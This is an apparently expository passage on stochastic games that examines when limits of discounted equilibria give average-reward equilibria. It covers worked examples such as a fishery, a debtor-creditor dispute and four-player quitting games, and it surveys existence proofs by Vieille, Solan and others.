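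1. Substituting r = g + h − Ph into the discounted sum makes most terms cancel. The discounted payoff from state s is

   g + λ [h(s) − h̄(s)], where h̄(s) = λ Σ (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹ (Pᵗh)(s), summed from t = 1.

Since h̄(s) is a weighted average of later relative values, the discounted payoff differs from g by at most λ times the spread of h.

2. Setting h to zero in one state leaves a linear system with exactly one solution, so g and h vary continuously with x. The stationary profiles form a closed and bounded set. Some finite H therefore bounds the spread of h for all profiles and all players.

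3. Let x_λ be a stationary discounted equilibrium, and suppose that one player switches to another stationary strategy. The average reward after the switch is at most the discounted payoff after the switch plus λH. That discounted payoff is no higher than the player's payoff in x_λ, which is at most the average reward of x_λ plus λH. The player therefore gains at most 2λH in average reward.

4. Along a sequence of λ's for which x_λ converges, 2λH tends to 0. Average rewards are continuous in the profile, so no player can gain by deviating from the limit profile.

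Step 3 gives claim D with ε = 2λH, and step 4 gives claims B and C. Claim A holds in every finite game for a suitable selection of stationary equilibria. The error bound in claim D can be improved to λH by the same argument as for a single decision maker.

Conversely, the proof shows that an exact stationary average-reward equilibrium is a 2λH-equilibrium of the discounted game at every λ, and a similar bound holds for long finite horizons. The limit profile is therefore a uniform ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Neyman combines Sobel's theorem with a result about imprecise time preferences. In a finite irreducible game, a profile of memoryless strategies can remain an approximate equilibrium when the players slightly misjudge their own or each other's patience.

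The proof allows transient states but requires a single recurrent class under every stationary profile, including the limit. In the original fishery, play has a single recurrent class whenever both boats overfish with positive probability q. But the relative value of the stocked sea is then (2 − q)/(q²/2), which grows without bound as q tends to 0. It is about 38,000 for the equilibrium at λ = 0.01, so the bound in step 1 is useless.

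### A fishery that recovers

Now suppose storms empty the stocked sea with probability 0.01 per stage and fish return to an empty sea with probability 0.08. If both boats overfish, the probability of collapse rises to 0.51. The payoffs are unchanged, and the game is irreducible.

If the boats use stationary strategies with collapse probability c, and a boat earns r per stage while the sea is stocked, that boat's average reward is 0.08r/(0.08 + c). The relative value of the stocked sea is r/(0.08 + c). This relative value is highest for a boat that always overfishes against a restrained rival, so H = 3/0.09, or about 33.

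In the discounted game, overfishing again gains a boat λ today but risks a collapse if the rival overfishes too. If each boat overfishes with probability q, they are indifferent when

q(1 − q) = 0.09 + λ/(1 − λ).

The smaller solution tends to 0.1 here. Without storms or returning fish, the 0.09 would disappear and that solution would be close to λ. Against a rival who overfishes with probability 0.1, a restrained boat earns 1.8 per stage while the sea is stocked, which is 8/9 of the time. A boat that always overfishes earns 2.8 per stage while the sea is stocked, but that is only 4/7 of the time. Both boats average 1.6 per stage, so the limit profile is an average-reward equilibrium.

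At λ = 0.01, each boat overfishes with probability 0.113. If the boats keep this profile, each averages 1.567, and either could average 1.577 by always restraining itself. This gain of about 0.01 is far below the bound of 0.67, and at λ = 0.001 the gain is only about 0.001. The theorem also covers the game's other equilibria. For example, "always overfish" is an equilibrium at every λ and under average reward, where it gives each boat about 0.14.

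The next table keeps λ at 0.01 and makes both states harder to leave.

| Chance of a storm | Chance that fish return | H | Average reward of the equilibrium for λ = 0.01 | Average reward from always restraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 33 | 1.567 | 1.577 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 333 | 1.724 | 1.743 | 0.019 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 3,333 | 1.654 | 1.758 | 0.104 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 33,333 | 1.113 | 1.759 | 0.646 |

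All four games are irreducible, and the limit argument is valid in each. But in the last game, the boats overfish more than 100 times as often at λ = 0.01 as in the limit profile. The discounted equilibrium approximates the limit profile well in that game only when λ is far below 0.00009, the combined chance of a storm and a recovery. For practical purposes, a game with very slow recovery behaves like one with irreversible transitions.

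### Robust Markov games

Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses the name "Markov game" for a stochastic game. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) extends robust decision processes to several players, each of whom judges a profile by the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. These may differ between players, so a game between two players with opposite stage payoffs need not be zero-sum, because each player evaluates the profile under the transitions that most favor the other.

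Roch and Wang prove that any limit of discounted robust equilibria as the discount factor tends to one is an average-reward robust equilibrium if the game is irreducible under every joint policy and every permitted set of transition probabilities, and the uncertainty set is closed, bounded and convex. They also show that λ = ε/D is small enough to keep the error of order ε, where D is a constant at least as large as the spread of the robust relative values.

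The proof in steps 1 to 4 above extends to worst-case payoffs. For each permitted set of transition probabilities, the discounted payoff is within λH of the average reward, and the same H works for the whole uncertainty set. The minimum discounted payoff over the set is therefore within λH of the minimum average reward, and the rest of the proof applies to these minimums. Discounted robust equilibria exist by a 2011 theorem of Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall, so this argument also gives a short proof that average-reward ones exist. Roch and Wang prove existence separately, by applying Kakutani's theorem to best replies under average reward.

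#### When players can connect the states

Their second existence theorem uses a weaker condition, which they call weakly communicating. Apart from states that play eventually leaves for good under every profile, each player must be able to get from any state to any other with positive probability, whatever stationary strategies the others use. Each player's optimal relative values must also be unique up to a constant. Under this condition, some profiles may leave play stuck in one part of the game, so the average reward need not be continuous in the profile. Roch and Wang prove that a stationary robust equilibrium still exists, but their theorem about limits of discounted equilibria assumes irreducibility.

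For games without uncertainty about the transitions, the limit carries over under this weaker condition too. When the opponents' strategies are fixed, a player's best average reward is the same from every starting state. Let R be the range of the stage payoffs, and let T be the longest expected time a player needs to travel between two states using the fastest strategy. T stays finite over all the opponents' stationary strategies, because a route that works against one profile works almost as well against nearby ones.

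A player can move from a bad state to a good one while losing at most RT in total reward, so the optimal relative values differ by at most RT. The bound for a single decision maker then implies that a discounted best reply loses at most λRT in average reward, which gives claim D.

Claim C follows from the optimality equation, which the best discounted reply satisfies in the form

c + h = max [r + (1 − λ)Ph].

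Here c is the discounted payoff from a reference state, and h is each state's discounted payoff minus c, divided by λ. Because h stays bounded, some sequence of these equations converges to g + h = max [r + Ph]. Every action that the limit strategy uses attains this maximum, and using such actions repeatedly earns the average g, so the limit strategy is a best reply under average reward. The players may stop moving between states in the limit, but none of them would gain by moving, though any of them still could.

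#### A three-state example

Roch and Wang also argue that robust games without such conditions may have no stationary equilibrium. In their example, two players each choose one of two actions in a starting state. Play then moves permanently to a good state, which gives player 1 a reward of one unit per stage, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. If the actions differ, play moves to the bad state. If they match, play moves to the good state either with certainty or with a small probability ε, depending on the matching pair and on which of two possible transition rules applies.

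If player 2's payoff is the exact negative of player 1's worst-case payoff, player 1 can guarantee at most ε/2, while player 2 cannot hold player 1 below ε/(1 + ε). Because of this gap, no equilibrium can exist. But under the definition that Roch and Wang use elsewhere, player 2 also considers their own worst case, and both players choosing each action with probability 1/2 is then an equilibrium. The example also provides little information about the limit, because discounting multiplies player 1's payoff by 1 − λ and leaves the same gap.

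The Big Match is a simpler proof of the general claim. An ordinary game is a robust game whose uncertainty set contains only one set of transition probabilities, and the Big Match is an ordinary game with no stationary average-reward equilibrium.

### Discounting as a stand-in in multi-agent learning

Learning algorithms often use a discount factor δ near one when the objective is a long-run average. The bounds above justify this for irreducible games if λH is small. At δ = 0.99, λH is below 0.1 only when H is below 10. If an algorithm finds only an η-equilibrium of the discounted game, the bound becomes η + 2λH. Here η is measured in discounted payoffs multiplied by λ, so at δ = 0.99 an error of one unit in the unnormalized discounted sum is an error of 0.01 in η.

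Roch and Wang tested the approximation in random games with 20 states and five actions. Five states had a mean reward of 2 and the other 15 had a mean of −2, and moves within a group were five times as likely as moves between groups. They computed policies for discount factors δ from 0.5 to 0.99 and evaluated player 1's worst-case average reward. The discounted policies did worse than the policy computed for average reward, but the gap shrank as δ rose towards one.

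This fits the formula for two states. If each group is treated as one state and moves are otherwise even, play leaves the good group with probability 3/8 and the bad group with probability 1/16. The relative values then differ by about 4/(3/8 + 1/16), or 9, which is small compared with the 100 or so stages that matter at δ = 0.99. The experiment does not test games with slow or irreversible transitions, and it tracks only player 1's payoff, which can be lower simply because the players have reached a different equilibrium. Measuring how much each player could gain by deviating would test the approximation directly.

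In games with irreversible transitions, raising δ may not make discounted equilibria carry over to average reward. Sorin's game and the three-player quitting game have stationary discounted equilibria at every δ, but under average reward a player can always gain a substantial amount by deviating from them. Even an algorithm that solved the discounted game exactly would therefore return the wrong strategies for average reward.

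### One player controls the transitions

The limit of discounted equilibria also carries over to average reward if only one player's actions affect the transition probabilities, even when some transitions are irreversible. Thuijsman lists these single-controller games among the classes with stationary average-reward solutions.

The other players influence only current payoffs, so in a discounted equilibrium they choose, in each state, actions that maximise their payoff at that stage, whatever λ is. The same choices maximise their average reward, because these players cannot change how much time play spends in each state.

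The controller faces a decision problem in which the other players' strategies affect the rewards but not the transition probabilities. The controller has finitely many pure stationary strategies, each with a fixed transition matrix, so there is a constant C such that the discounted payoff and average reward of each of these strategies differ by at most λC.

At a discounted equilibrium, any pure strategy that uses only the controller's equilibrium actions is a best discounted reply. The average rewards of these strategies are within λC of the controller's discounted payoff. Mixing these actions also gives an average within λC of that payoff, and no other strategy can average more than λC above it. The controller can therefore gain at most 2λC by deviating, so claim D holds. The transition matrices of the pure strategies do not change as λ tends to 0, so the same comparison gives claim C.

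The partnership is just outside this class because, although only partner 2 can dissolve the firm, partner 1's payoff forever after depends on whether partner 1 was working or shirking at that moment. If dissolution always gave each partner a payoff of 1, partner 2 would be the only controller. Partner 1 would then shirk whenever the firm had any chance of surviving, and partner 2 would dissolve it at once at every λ below 1.

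### Perfect information and additive games

In zero-sum games with perfect information, optimal pure stationary strategies carry over exactly. If the game is not zero-sum, equilibria still exist under average reward, but the discounted equilibria may not lead to them.

#### A dispute between two players who take turns

A debtor and a creditor take turns. On the debtor's turn, the debtor can settle, which gives the debtor −1 and the creditor 2 at that stage and every later one. On the creditor's turn, the creditor can sue, which gives the debtor −2 and the creditor 1 from then on. While both wait, each receives 0.

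For small λ, the only stationary profile that is an equilibrium from both starting states makes each player end the dispute on their turn with probability

λ(2 − λ)/(1 − λ²),

or about 2λ. To see why both must randomise, suppose first that the debtor always settles. The creditor then prefers to wait, but if the creditor never sues, the debtor will not settle. If the debtor never settles, the creditor sues at once, and the debtor would rather settle first.

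When play starts at the debtor's turn, the discounted payoffs to the debtor and creditor are −1 and 1/(1 − λ), which tend to (−1, 1). In the limit profile, both wait forever and receive 0, so the creditor could gain 1 by suing. Claim C therefore fails. If the players keep using the equilibrium for λ = 0.01, the dispute eventually ends, and their average rewards are about −1.495 and 1.505. The debtor could get −1 by settling at once, and the creditor could get 2 by never suing, so claim D fails too.

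Claim B also fails. In an average-reward equilibrium, the dispute must end, because a creditor who expected it to continue forever would sue. Whether it ends in a settlement or a suit, the creditor receives 3 more than the debtor. In the limit of the discounted payoffs, the creditor receives only 2 more, so the limit is not an average-reward equilibrium payoff even though the players see each other's actions.

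Under average reward, the debtor can simply settle on the first turn for fear of being sued. The payoffs are then (−1, 2).

#### Equilibria with threats

Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997), in *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes*, show that equilibria of this kind exist in every finite perfect-information game, with any number of players. For each player i, they consider the zero-sum game in which i tries to maximise i's average reward and the other players try to minimise it. By Liggett and Lippman's theorem, both sides have pure stationary optimal strategies in this game.

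Each player starts with their own optimal strategy, which guarantees them at least their min-max value. If player i ever takes a different action, the others switch permanently to the strategies that minimise i's payoff. They notice the deviation at once because the prescribed actions are not random. The deviation cannot raise i's expected min-max value, and any immediate gain does not affect the average, so no player can profit by deviating and the equilibrium is exact.

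The proof also works for games with additive rewards and additive transitions. In these games, each stage payoff and each transition probability is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. The fishery has additive payoffs, because overfishing always adds 1 to a boat's own payoff and takes 2 from its rival's, but its transitions are not additive, because the fishery collapses only if both boats overfish.

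Thuijsman and Raghavan use a similar method for two-player games with switching control, where one player controls the transitions in each state but the controller may differ between states. One player may have to randomise, so the opponent checks over time whether that player uses each action as often as expected. This method gives ε-equilibria, but the proof does not extend to three players, because a player may be able to guarantee less than the lowest payoff to which the other two can hold that player. In one of their single-state examples, player 1 can guarantee only 1/2, but two opponents who randomise independently cannot hold player 1 below 3/4.

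Every perfect-information game has additive rewards and transitions as well as switching control, so the dispute shows that the limit can fail in all of these classes. Stationary strategies of any kind can also fail, as in Thuijsman's four-state game with perfect information. But Thuijsman and Raghavan cite a result that stationary ε-equilibria exist in additive games with a single non-absorbing state.

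*Stochastic games on a product state space* proves existence for another class of games, in which each player has their own part of the state and controls only how that part changes, while payoffs may depend on the whole state. If the transitions do not force play into periodic cycles, these games have an exact average-reward equilibrium for any number of players. The proof constructs it from sets of states that the players can move between, rather than taking a limit of discounted equilibria.

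### Common payoffs

If all players always receive the same payoff, they can act as one decision maker who chooses everyone's actions. By Blackwell's theorem, some pure joint policy is optimal for all sufficiently small λ and for the average reward. No player can improve on it alone, so it is an equilibrium under both criteria. All four claims hold if the players select this policy at every small λ.

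Other discounted equilibria may still fail. Suppose two boats share their catch equally. Each receives 2 if both restrain themselves, 3 if exactly one overfishes and 4 if both overfish, but then the stock collapses forever with probability 1/2. For small λ, the best policy is for one particular boat to overfish and the other to restrain itself, which gives each boat 3 forever.

There is also an equilibrium in which each boat overfishes with probability q, where

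q(2 + q) = 2λ/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.01, q is about 0.01 and each boat receives 2.01. In the limit profile, both boats restrain themselves and receive 2, although either could raise the average reward of both to 3 by overfishing. If they keep the equilibrium for λ = 0.01, the stock eventually collapses and they average 0, although either could average 2.01 by restraining itself. Claims C and D therefore fail for this equilibrium. Players with shared interests have no conflict but must still coordinate their actions, so a learning algorithm with a common reward is safe only if it finds the best joint policy or another equilibrium that carries over.

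### Folk theorems

Players who use memory can reach many payoffs that stationary equilibria cannot. A folk theorem describes all the payoffs that sufficiently patient players can support. Prajit Dutta proved one for stochastic games in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995), where the players observe the state and all past actions. Dutta's main assumptions are:

- the set of feasible long-run average payoffs is the same from every starting state;
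- each player's long-run min-max value is the same from every starting state;
- the feasible payoffs vary in enough directions for the players to punish one player without punishing everyone equally.

Every feasible payoff that gives all players strictly more than their min-max values is then an equilibrium payoff for all small enough λ. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, so no player gains by deviating after any history, including during a punishment.

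The fishery with storms satisfies these assumptions. A boat's min-max value is about 0.14, and its rival can hold it to that value by always overfishing. If both boats always restrain themselves, each averages 16/9, or about 1.78. Patient boats can therefore come close to 1.78 by threatening to punish overfishing. The stationary equilibrium in which they rarely overfish gives them only 1.6 in the limit.

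The folk theorem gives versions of claims A and B for the whole set of equilibrium payoffs. That set converges, and its limit consists of payoffs that average-reward equilibria can support. The theorem does not settle claims C and D, which concern particular stationary strategies, because its strategies use memory and may have to differ for each λ.

Drew Fudenberg and Yuichi Yamamoto extended the result in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (2011). The players see the state and a public signal, such as a market price, but may not see each other's actions. The signals must make deviations by different players statistically distinguishable. "Irreducible" has a weaker meaning in their paper than here, requiring only that no single player can stop play from moving between all the states. The other players can then ensure that today's state has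 little effect on the distant future. The proof follows incentives from one visit to a state to the next.

*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Johannes Hörner, Takuo Sugaya, Satoru Takahashi and Nicolas Vieille, 2011) assumes directly that the limiting set of equilibrium payoffs does not depend on the starting state, and gives an algorithm that computes this set as λ tends to 0. It also proves a folk theorem under a condition on how the players' actions affect the joint probabilities of the signal and the next state, so the next state can provide evidence of a deviation.

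A game with several absorbing states that have different payoffs violates the assumptions about the starting state. In Sorin's game, many payoffs are feasible before an exit, but only (1, 0) is feasible after one exit and only (0, 2) after the other. This matters because folk theorems rely on future rewards and punishments. To make a player accept a small loss today, the others promise slightly better treatment later, and they must be able to keep that promise in whatever state comes next. They cannot keep it after an exit in Sorin's game because the payoffs are then fixed.

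Independence from the starting state is sufficient for cooperation but not necessary. The original fishery violates it, because only (0, 0) is feasible once the sea is empty. The boats can still support (2, 2) with threats, since one greedy boat does no permanent damage before its rival can respond.

### Removing one feature at a time

The next table starts from a finite game with several players, simultaneous moves, conflicting interests and irreversible transitions. Each row removes one feature and keeps the others.

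| Feature removed | What carries over | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible transitions, so that the game is irreducible | Claims B, C and D hold for every convergent family of stationary discounted equilibria, with an error of at most 2λH in claim D. Claim A holds for a suitable selection. | H can be so large that the result is useless at realistic values of λ. |
| All players but one | All four claims hold, and below a positive threshold for λ the discounted-optimal strategy is exactly optimal for the average reward. | The threshold can be extremely small. |
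| Simultaneous moves | Exact average-reward equilibria with threats exist. In zero-sum games, all four claims also hold. | In other games, claims B, C and D can fail for stationary discounted equilibria, as in the dispute between debtor and creditor. |
| Conflicting interests, so that all payoffs are common | All four claims hold for the best joint policy. | Claims C and D can fail for other equilibria, as when the boats share their catch. |
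| Shared control of the transitions | Claims B, C and D hold for every convergent family of stationary discounted equilibria. Claim A holds for a suitable selection. | The limit can fail if another player affects where an exit leads, as in the partnership. |

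## How average-reward equilibria are found when the direct limit fails

Discounted equilibria remain useful when claims B, C and D fail. Their limits show which exits the players could use and how much each player must receive. Adding threats can often turn these limits into an average-reward ε-equilibrium. This method works for every absorbing game with two or three players, but it fails for at least one four-player game.

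### Two players and one non-absorbing state

Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that every two-player absorbing game has an average-reward ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Like the limit argument, their proof starts with stationary discounted equilibria x_λ that converge to x₀ and whose payoffs converge to g. They use only two facts about the limit and do not assume that x₀ is an equilibrium.

1. Each player's payoff in g is at least the min-max value, because the discounted min-max values converge to it.

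2. A player who deviates from x₀ in a way that makes an exit certain averages at most their payoff in g. Against the opponent's strategy in x_λ, the same deviation exits within a bounded number of stages on average, so discounting hardly changes its payoff when λ is small. It cannot beat the equilibrium at any λ, so it cannot beat g in the limit.

Therefore, only deviations that keep play going can be profitable, and these give the opponent time to respond with a threat. The payoff the players should aim for depends on whether x₀ leads to exit and, if not, on how much they earn by staying.

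#### The limit profile exits

If play is certain to exit under x₀, the average reward of x₀ is g. The players follow x₀ until a late stage N, by which an exit is almost certain. If play has still not exited, each player then holds the other to the min-max value. A deviator receives at most g from exits before stage N and roughly the min-max value afterwards, so no deviation gains more than ε. In the fishery, "always overfish" is such an x₀.

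#### Staying pays enough

Suppose x₀ never exits and its stage payoff r(x₀) gives both players at least g. The players follow x₀ forever, and each checks how often the other uses each action. After a long enough trial period, a player who follows x₀ has only a small chance of ever failing this test. If a player fails, the other punishes them forever.

If the discounted weight α of the stages before an exit tends to 1, then r(x₀) = g and this construction applies. In the fishery, it replaces the equilibrium with rare overfishing by restraint backed by threats. It also works in some games where α has a smaller limit. In the partnership, α is always 1/2, and r(x₀) = (1.5, 1) gives both partners at least as much as g = (1, 1). Partner 1 can therefore shirk half the time while partner 2 stays, as long as partner 2 threatens to dissolve the firm if partner 1 shirks more often. The absorbing payoff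 r\* would be the wrong target here because it tends to (0.5, 1), which gives partner 1 less than the min-max value of 1.

#### Staying pays too little

Now suppose that x₀ never exits and gives one player, say player 2, less than g. For small λ, player 2 could switch to the limit strategy without losing anything, because the limit strategy uses only actions that the equilibrium strategy also uses. Staying forever would give player 2 too little, so player 1's rare actions must cause exits.

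Let e be the players' average payoffs from these exits when player 2 uses the limit strategy. In Sorin's game, e is the limit of r\*. Player 2 gets more in e than in g, because player 2's payoff in g is a weighted average of the payoff in e and a lower payoff from staying. Player 1 gets the same in e as in g, because player 1 uses the exiting actions at every small λ and is indifferent between them and the other equilibrium actions. Waiting for the exit lowers player 2's discounted payoff but has no weight in the average reward, so the players should aim for e.

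In Sorin's game, e is (1/2, 1), one end of the segment of average-reward equilibrium payoffs. A small constant probability of Top would let player 2 gain by always playing Right, so Vrieze and Thuijsman adapt a strategy that Kohlberg designed for zero-sum absorbing games. Let m be the number of times player 2 has played Right minus the number of times player 2 has played Left, or 0 if the difference is negative. Player 1 plays Top with probability

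ε²(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If player 2 tosses a fair coin at every stage, m keeps returning to 0 and play is certain to exit. If player 2 always plays Right, the probability that player 1 ever plays Top is at most ε² + ε²(1 − ε) + ε²(1 − ε)² + … = ε. If play has not exited by a late deadline, player 1 holds player 2's payoff to 2/3 from then on. With ε = 0.1, always playing Right therefore gives player 2 at most about 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 2/3 = 0.8, less than the 1 from tossing the coin.

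Vrieze and Thuijsman present a version of the game in which player 2 controls the exit. The discounted payoffs are again (1/2, 2/3), but the same calculation gives e = (2/3, 2/3), the other end of the segment.

When α tends to 0, the wait does not lower payoffs even under discounting, and e equals g for both players. Player 2 is then indifferent between all the actions in the limit strategy, so player 1 needs no counter and can exit with a small constant probability.

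The next table applies the method to five equilibria from earlier sections.

| Equilibrium | g | r(x₀) | Limit of r\* | Average-reward target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery, always overfish | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0), by exiting |
| Fishery, rare overfishing | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2), by staying |
| Big Match | (1/2, −1/2) | (1/2, −1/2) | (1/2, −1/2) | (1/2, −1/2), by staying |
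| Partnership | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1), by staying |
| Sorin's game | (1/2, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1) | (1/2, 1), by exiting |

In the Big Match, player 1 avoids Top as long as player 2 plays Left and Right equally often. If player 2 stops doing so, player 1 switches to the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy, which guarantees an average reward of nearly 1/2 from then on.

The strategies in all these constructions are also uniform ε-equilibria, because Kohlberg's work provides threats that are effective in every sufficiently long game.

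### Three players and one non-absorbing state

A third player creates two new problems. An exit that suits two players may leave the third below the min-max value. Several players may also cause exits, and each must be willing to do so.

Solan solved both problems in *Three-Player Absorbing Games* (1999), which proves that every such game has an average-reward equilibrium payoff. The proof first changes the payoffs before an exit, giving each player the smaller of the expected stage payoff r(x) and the player's min-max value v. The payoffs after an exit stay the same. *(Min Max)2=Min Max* (Solan, 1997) had already introduced this altered game. The altered game's discounted min-max values tend to the original v, so the cap does not lower the payoff a player can demand.

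The capped payoffs are still continuous and have the shape that fixed-point theorems require, so the altered game has a stationary discounted equilibrium at every λ. Let x₀ and g now be the limits of these equilibria and their payoffs. There are three possibilities:

- If x₀ exits, the players follow it and punish anyone who prevents the exit.
- If x₀ never exits and α tends to 1, g is the capped payoff from staying. Each player's payoff in g is at least v, so the uncapped payoff is too, and the players can stay and use threats.
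- If x₀ never exits and α has a limit below 1, the capped payoff from staying is at most v, which is at most g. Since g is a weighted average of this payoff and the limit of r\*, the limit of r\* is at least g for every player.

The last inequality fails in the original partnership, where exits give partner 1 only 0.5. Under the cap, partner 1 gets 1 per stage by working and no more by shirking, so "work and stay" is an equilibrium of the altered game at every λ. In the original game, the threat of dissolution supports this profile, which gives payoffs (1, 2).

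The cap ensures that the exits give everyone a high enough payoff on average, but each player must still be willing to carry out their part. In *Uniform Equilibrium*, Solan gives two conditions under which the players can use a given mixture of exits with total payoff z. Each solo exit in the mixture must give the exiting player exactly their payoff in z, and no other solo exit may give the player who makes it more than their payoff in z. If no mixture satisfies these conditions, a combinatorial argument shows that the game has a cyclic equilibrium.

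Equilibrium play in the three-player quitting game of Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze has to be cyclic. The cap has no effect in this game, because everyone earns 0 before an exit and no payoff is negative. The limit of r\* is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), the centre of the small triangle, where nobody is willing to quit. The triangle is therefore not empty, and the players can reach the payoffs on its edges by taking turns.

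The same technique works for absorbing games with any number of players split into two teams, if teammates have the same payoffs. Solan later extended the altered game to games with several non-absorbing states. In that version, each player's states fall into groups, each with its own number, and the altered game also depends on λ and the starting state. Solan used it to prove that uniform equilibria exist in a further class of games.

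### Two players and several non-absorbing states

Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. The first part of the proof, *Two-player stochastic games I*, reduces the problem to a simpler class of games. Vieille (2001) explains in *Two-player games* that the reduction identifies "solvable sets" of states that one can treat as absorbing. Every equilibrium payoff of the reduced game is also an equilibrium payoff of the original.

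*Stochastic Games with 2 Non-Absorbing States* (Solan, 2000) describes the remaining games as ones in which both players earn 0 until absorption and player 2's payoff after absorption is always positive. If player 2 uses every action with positive probability in every state, absorption is certain whatever player 1 does.

*Two-player stochastic games II* solves this class without discounting. For each small ε, Vieille pairs player 1's best replies with player 2's almost optimal replies that use every action. Player 2's replies make absorption certain, so the average reward is continuous and a fixed-point theorem applies. In Fink's proof, discounting provides the continuity. Vieille then lets ε tend to 0 and builds the equilibrium from the limits of the fixed points.

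Solan used a related method to prove that equilibria exist in games with at most two non-absorbing states. The method approximates the original game with games in which player 2 must use every action. As with discounting, the limit of the equilibrium payoffs in these games need not be an equilibrium payoff of the original game. Solan gives an example with more states in which the method fails.

One of Solan's examples shows how players can combine different exits. Play can leave state 1 in two ways. If both players take a rare action together, play ends with payoffs (4, 1) with probability 1/3 and otherwise moves to state 2. If player 2 takes a different rare action alone, play ends with payoffs (3, 0) with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to state 2. From state 2, play is equally likely to return to state 1 or to end with payoffs (0, 0). Player 1 expects 2 from either exit, so is indifferent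 between them.

The players first try to leave together, each taking the required action with a small probability at every stage. If player 2 has taken that action a set number of times and they still haven't left, player 2 leaves alone. If they choose the number so that each way of leaving has probability 1/2, their payoffs from state 1 are (2, 4/17). A strategy with memory lets them control how often they use each exit.

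#### A discount that counts visits

Simon (2011), in *A Proof of the Vieille result using a kind of discount factor*, returns to discounting for the same class of games. Ordinary discounting treats all delays alike, so when player 2 chooses an action in one state, discounting penalises time that play later spends in other states, even if play never returns to the first state.

Simon therefore gives player 2 a separate discounted payoff for each state. A play that returns to the state n times before absorption has weight (1 − d)ⁿ, where d is a small discount rate, however many other states it visits. Suppose an action leads to a second state where absorption takes a million stages on average. With a discount rate of 0.0001, ordinary discounting reduces the final payoff to about 1 per cent of its value, while Simon's method does not reduce it because play does not return to the first state.

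Simon also removes the discount for actions that carry a large enough probability of never returning. But player 2 now behaves like a different player in each state, and in some states may prefer actions that delay absorption too much. If the discounted payoff falls too low in one of those states, Simon's construction makes player 2 use strategies based on the ordinary discounted game, which lead to absorption quickly.

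The resulting strategies let each player monitor the other. Simon shows that if the strategies use n situations and all payoffs lie within M of each other, an approximate equilibrium exists when no single-stage deviation gains more than ε³/(nM). This bound keeps many small gains from adding up to a large one. Simon sees no way to extend the proof to three players and thinks an extension is very unlikely.

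### A four-player game with no equilibrium near a stationary profile

The equilibria described so far share a form that Solan calls perturbed. The players stay close to one stationary profile, use other actions only rarely, and punish anyone who fails a statistical test. Even the three-player quitting game has ε-equilibria of this form, because the players can spread their turns over many stages and stay close to "never quit".

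Solan and Vieille found a four-player quitting game in which this is impossible. Everyone earns 0 while play continues. If one player quits alone, the payoffs are:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 3 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 4 alone | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Players 1 and 2 are partners, as are players 3 and 4. Each player most wants their partner to quit. A player who quits at the same stage as others receives at most 1.

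Suppose an ε-equilibrium stays close to "never quit". Two players then almost never quit at the same time, so the payoffs add up to about 5, and some player, say player 1, expects at least about 5/4. Player 1 will not quit until this expected payoff falls to about 1. It can fall only if player 2 was likely to quit but did not, because player 1 then loses the chance of receiving 4.

During this time, players 3 and 4 cannot be quitting much either. Each time one of them might have quit but did not, player 2's prospects would improve, and player 2 would stop quitting. So player 2 is almost the only one quitting, and each time player 2 fails to quit, players 3 and 4 avoid a payoff of 0 and expect more than before. Eventually both expect clearly more than 1. Each will then wait to quit until the other has been likely to quit, so neither can go first. But in any such equilibrium each player must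 end the game with a substantial probability, so no such ε-equilibrium exists when ε is small.

Solan and Vieille also show that there is no exact stationary equilibrium. Together, the two results rule out stationary ε-equilibria for small ε. If such profiles existed as ε tends to zero, a limit of them would either be "never quit" or be an exact equilibrium in which the game ends.

The game does have an exact equilibrium with a cycle of two stages, which a limit of stationary profiles cannot describe. Players 1 and 3 may quit at odd stages and players 2 and 4 at even stages. Solving the indifference conditions gives a quitting probability of about 0.25 for players 1 and 2 and about 0.27 for players 3 and 4. The expected payoffs at the first stage are about (1, 1.36, 1, 1.34). At every stage, two players from different pairs risk quitting together, and spreading the turns over more stages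 cannot make these probabilities small.

### Working backwards through one-shot games

Solan and Vieille replaced the limit of stationary equilibria with a sequence of one-shot games. For any payoff vector w, let G(w) be the game in which the players choose once whether to quit and receive w if everyone continues. Solan and Vieille looked for vectors w₁, w₂, w₃, … such that each wₖ is an equilibrium payoff of G(wₖ₊₁). If the players use the corresponding equilibria in order and play is certain to end, no one can gain by deviating.

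The four-player cycle alternates between two payoff vectors, (1, 1.36, 1, 1.34) and (1.36, 1, 1.34, 1). In the three-player game, G(1, 1, 2) has an equilibrium with payoff (1, 2, 1) in which player 1 quits with probability 1/2.

Everyone continuing may be an equilibrium of G(w), and the payoffs could then stay at w forever. To prevent this, Solan and Vieille assume that a player who quits alone receives 1 and that a player who quits with others receives at most 1. They consider payoff vectors w that give at least one player at most 1. In the equilibrium of G(w), some player is then indifferent about quitting and can raise the probability of quitting by ε without lowering anyone's payoff much. This produces an approximate equilibrium that ends the game with probability at least ε and still gives some player at most 1.

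The players need a play with a first stage followed by infinitely many others. Starting with w and repeatedly computing the payoff of the previous stage produces a play with an end but no fixed beginning. Solan and Vieille therefore take the set W of all allowed vectors, then the set of vectors that can come one stage before W, then two stages before it, and so on. These sets are closed and shrink without becoming empty, so some vector belongs to all of them. This vector can begin sequences of any finite length, and a subsequence of these converges to an infinite sequence.

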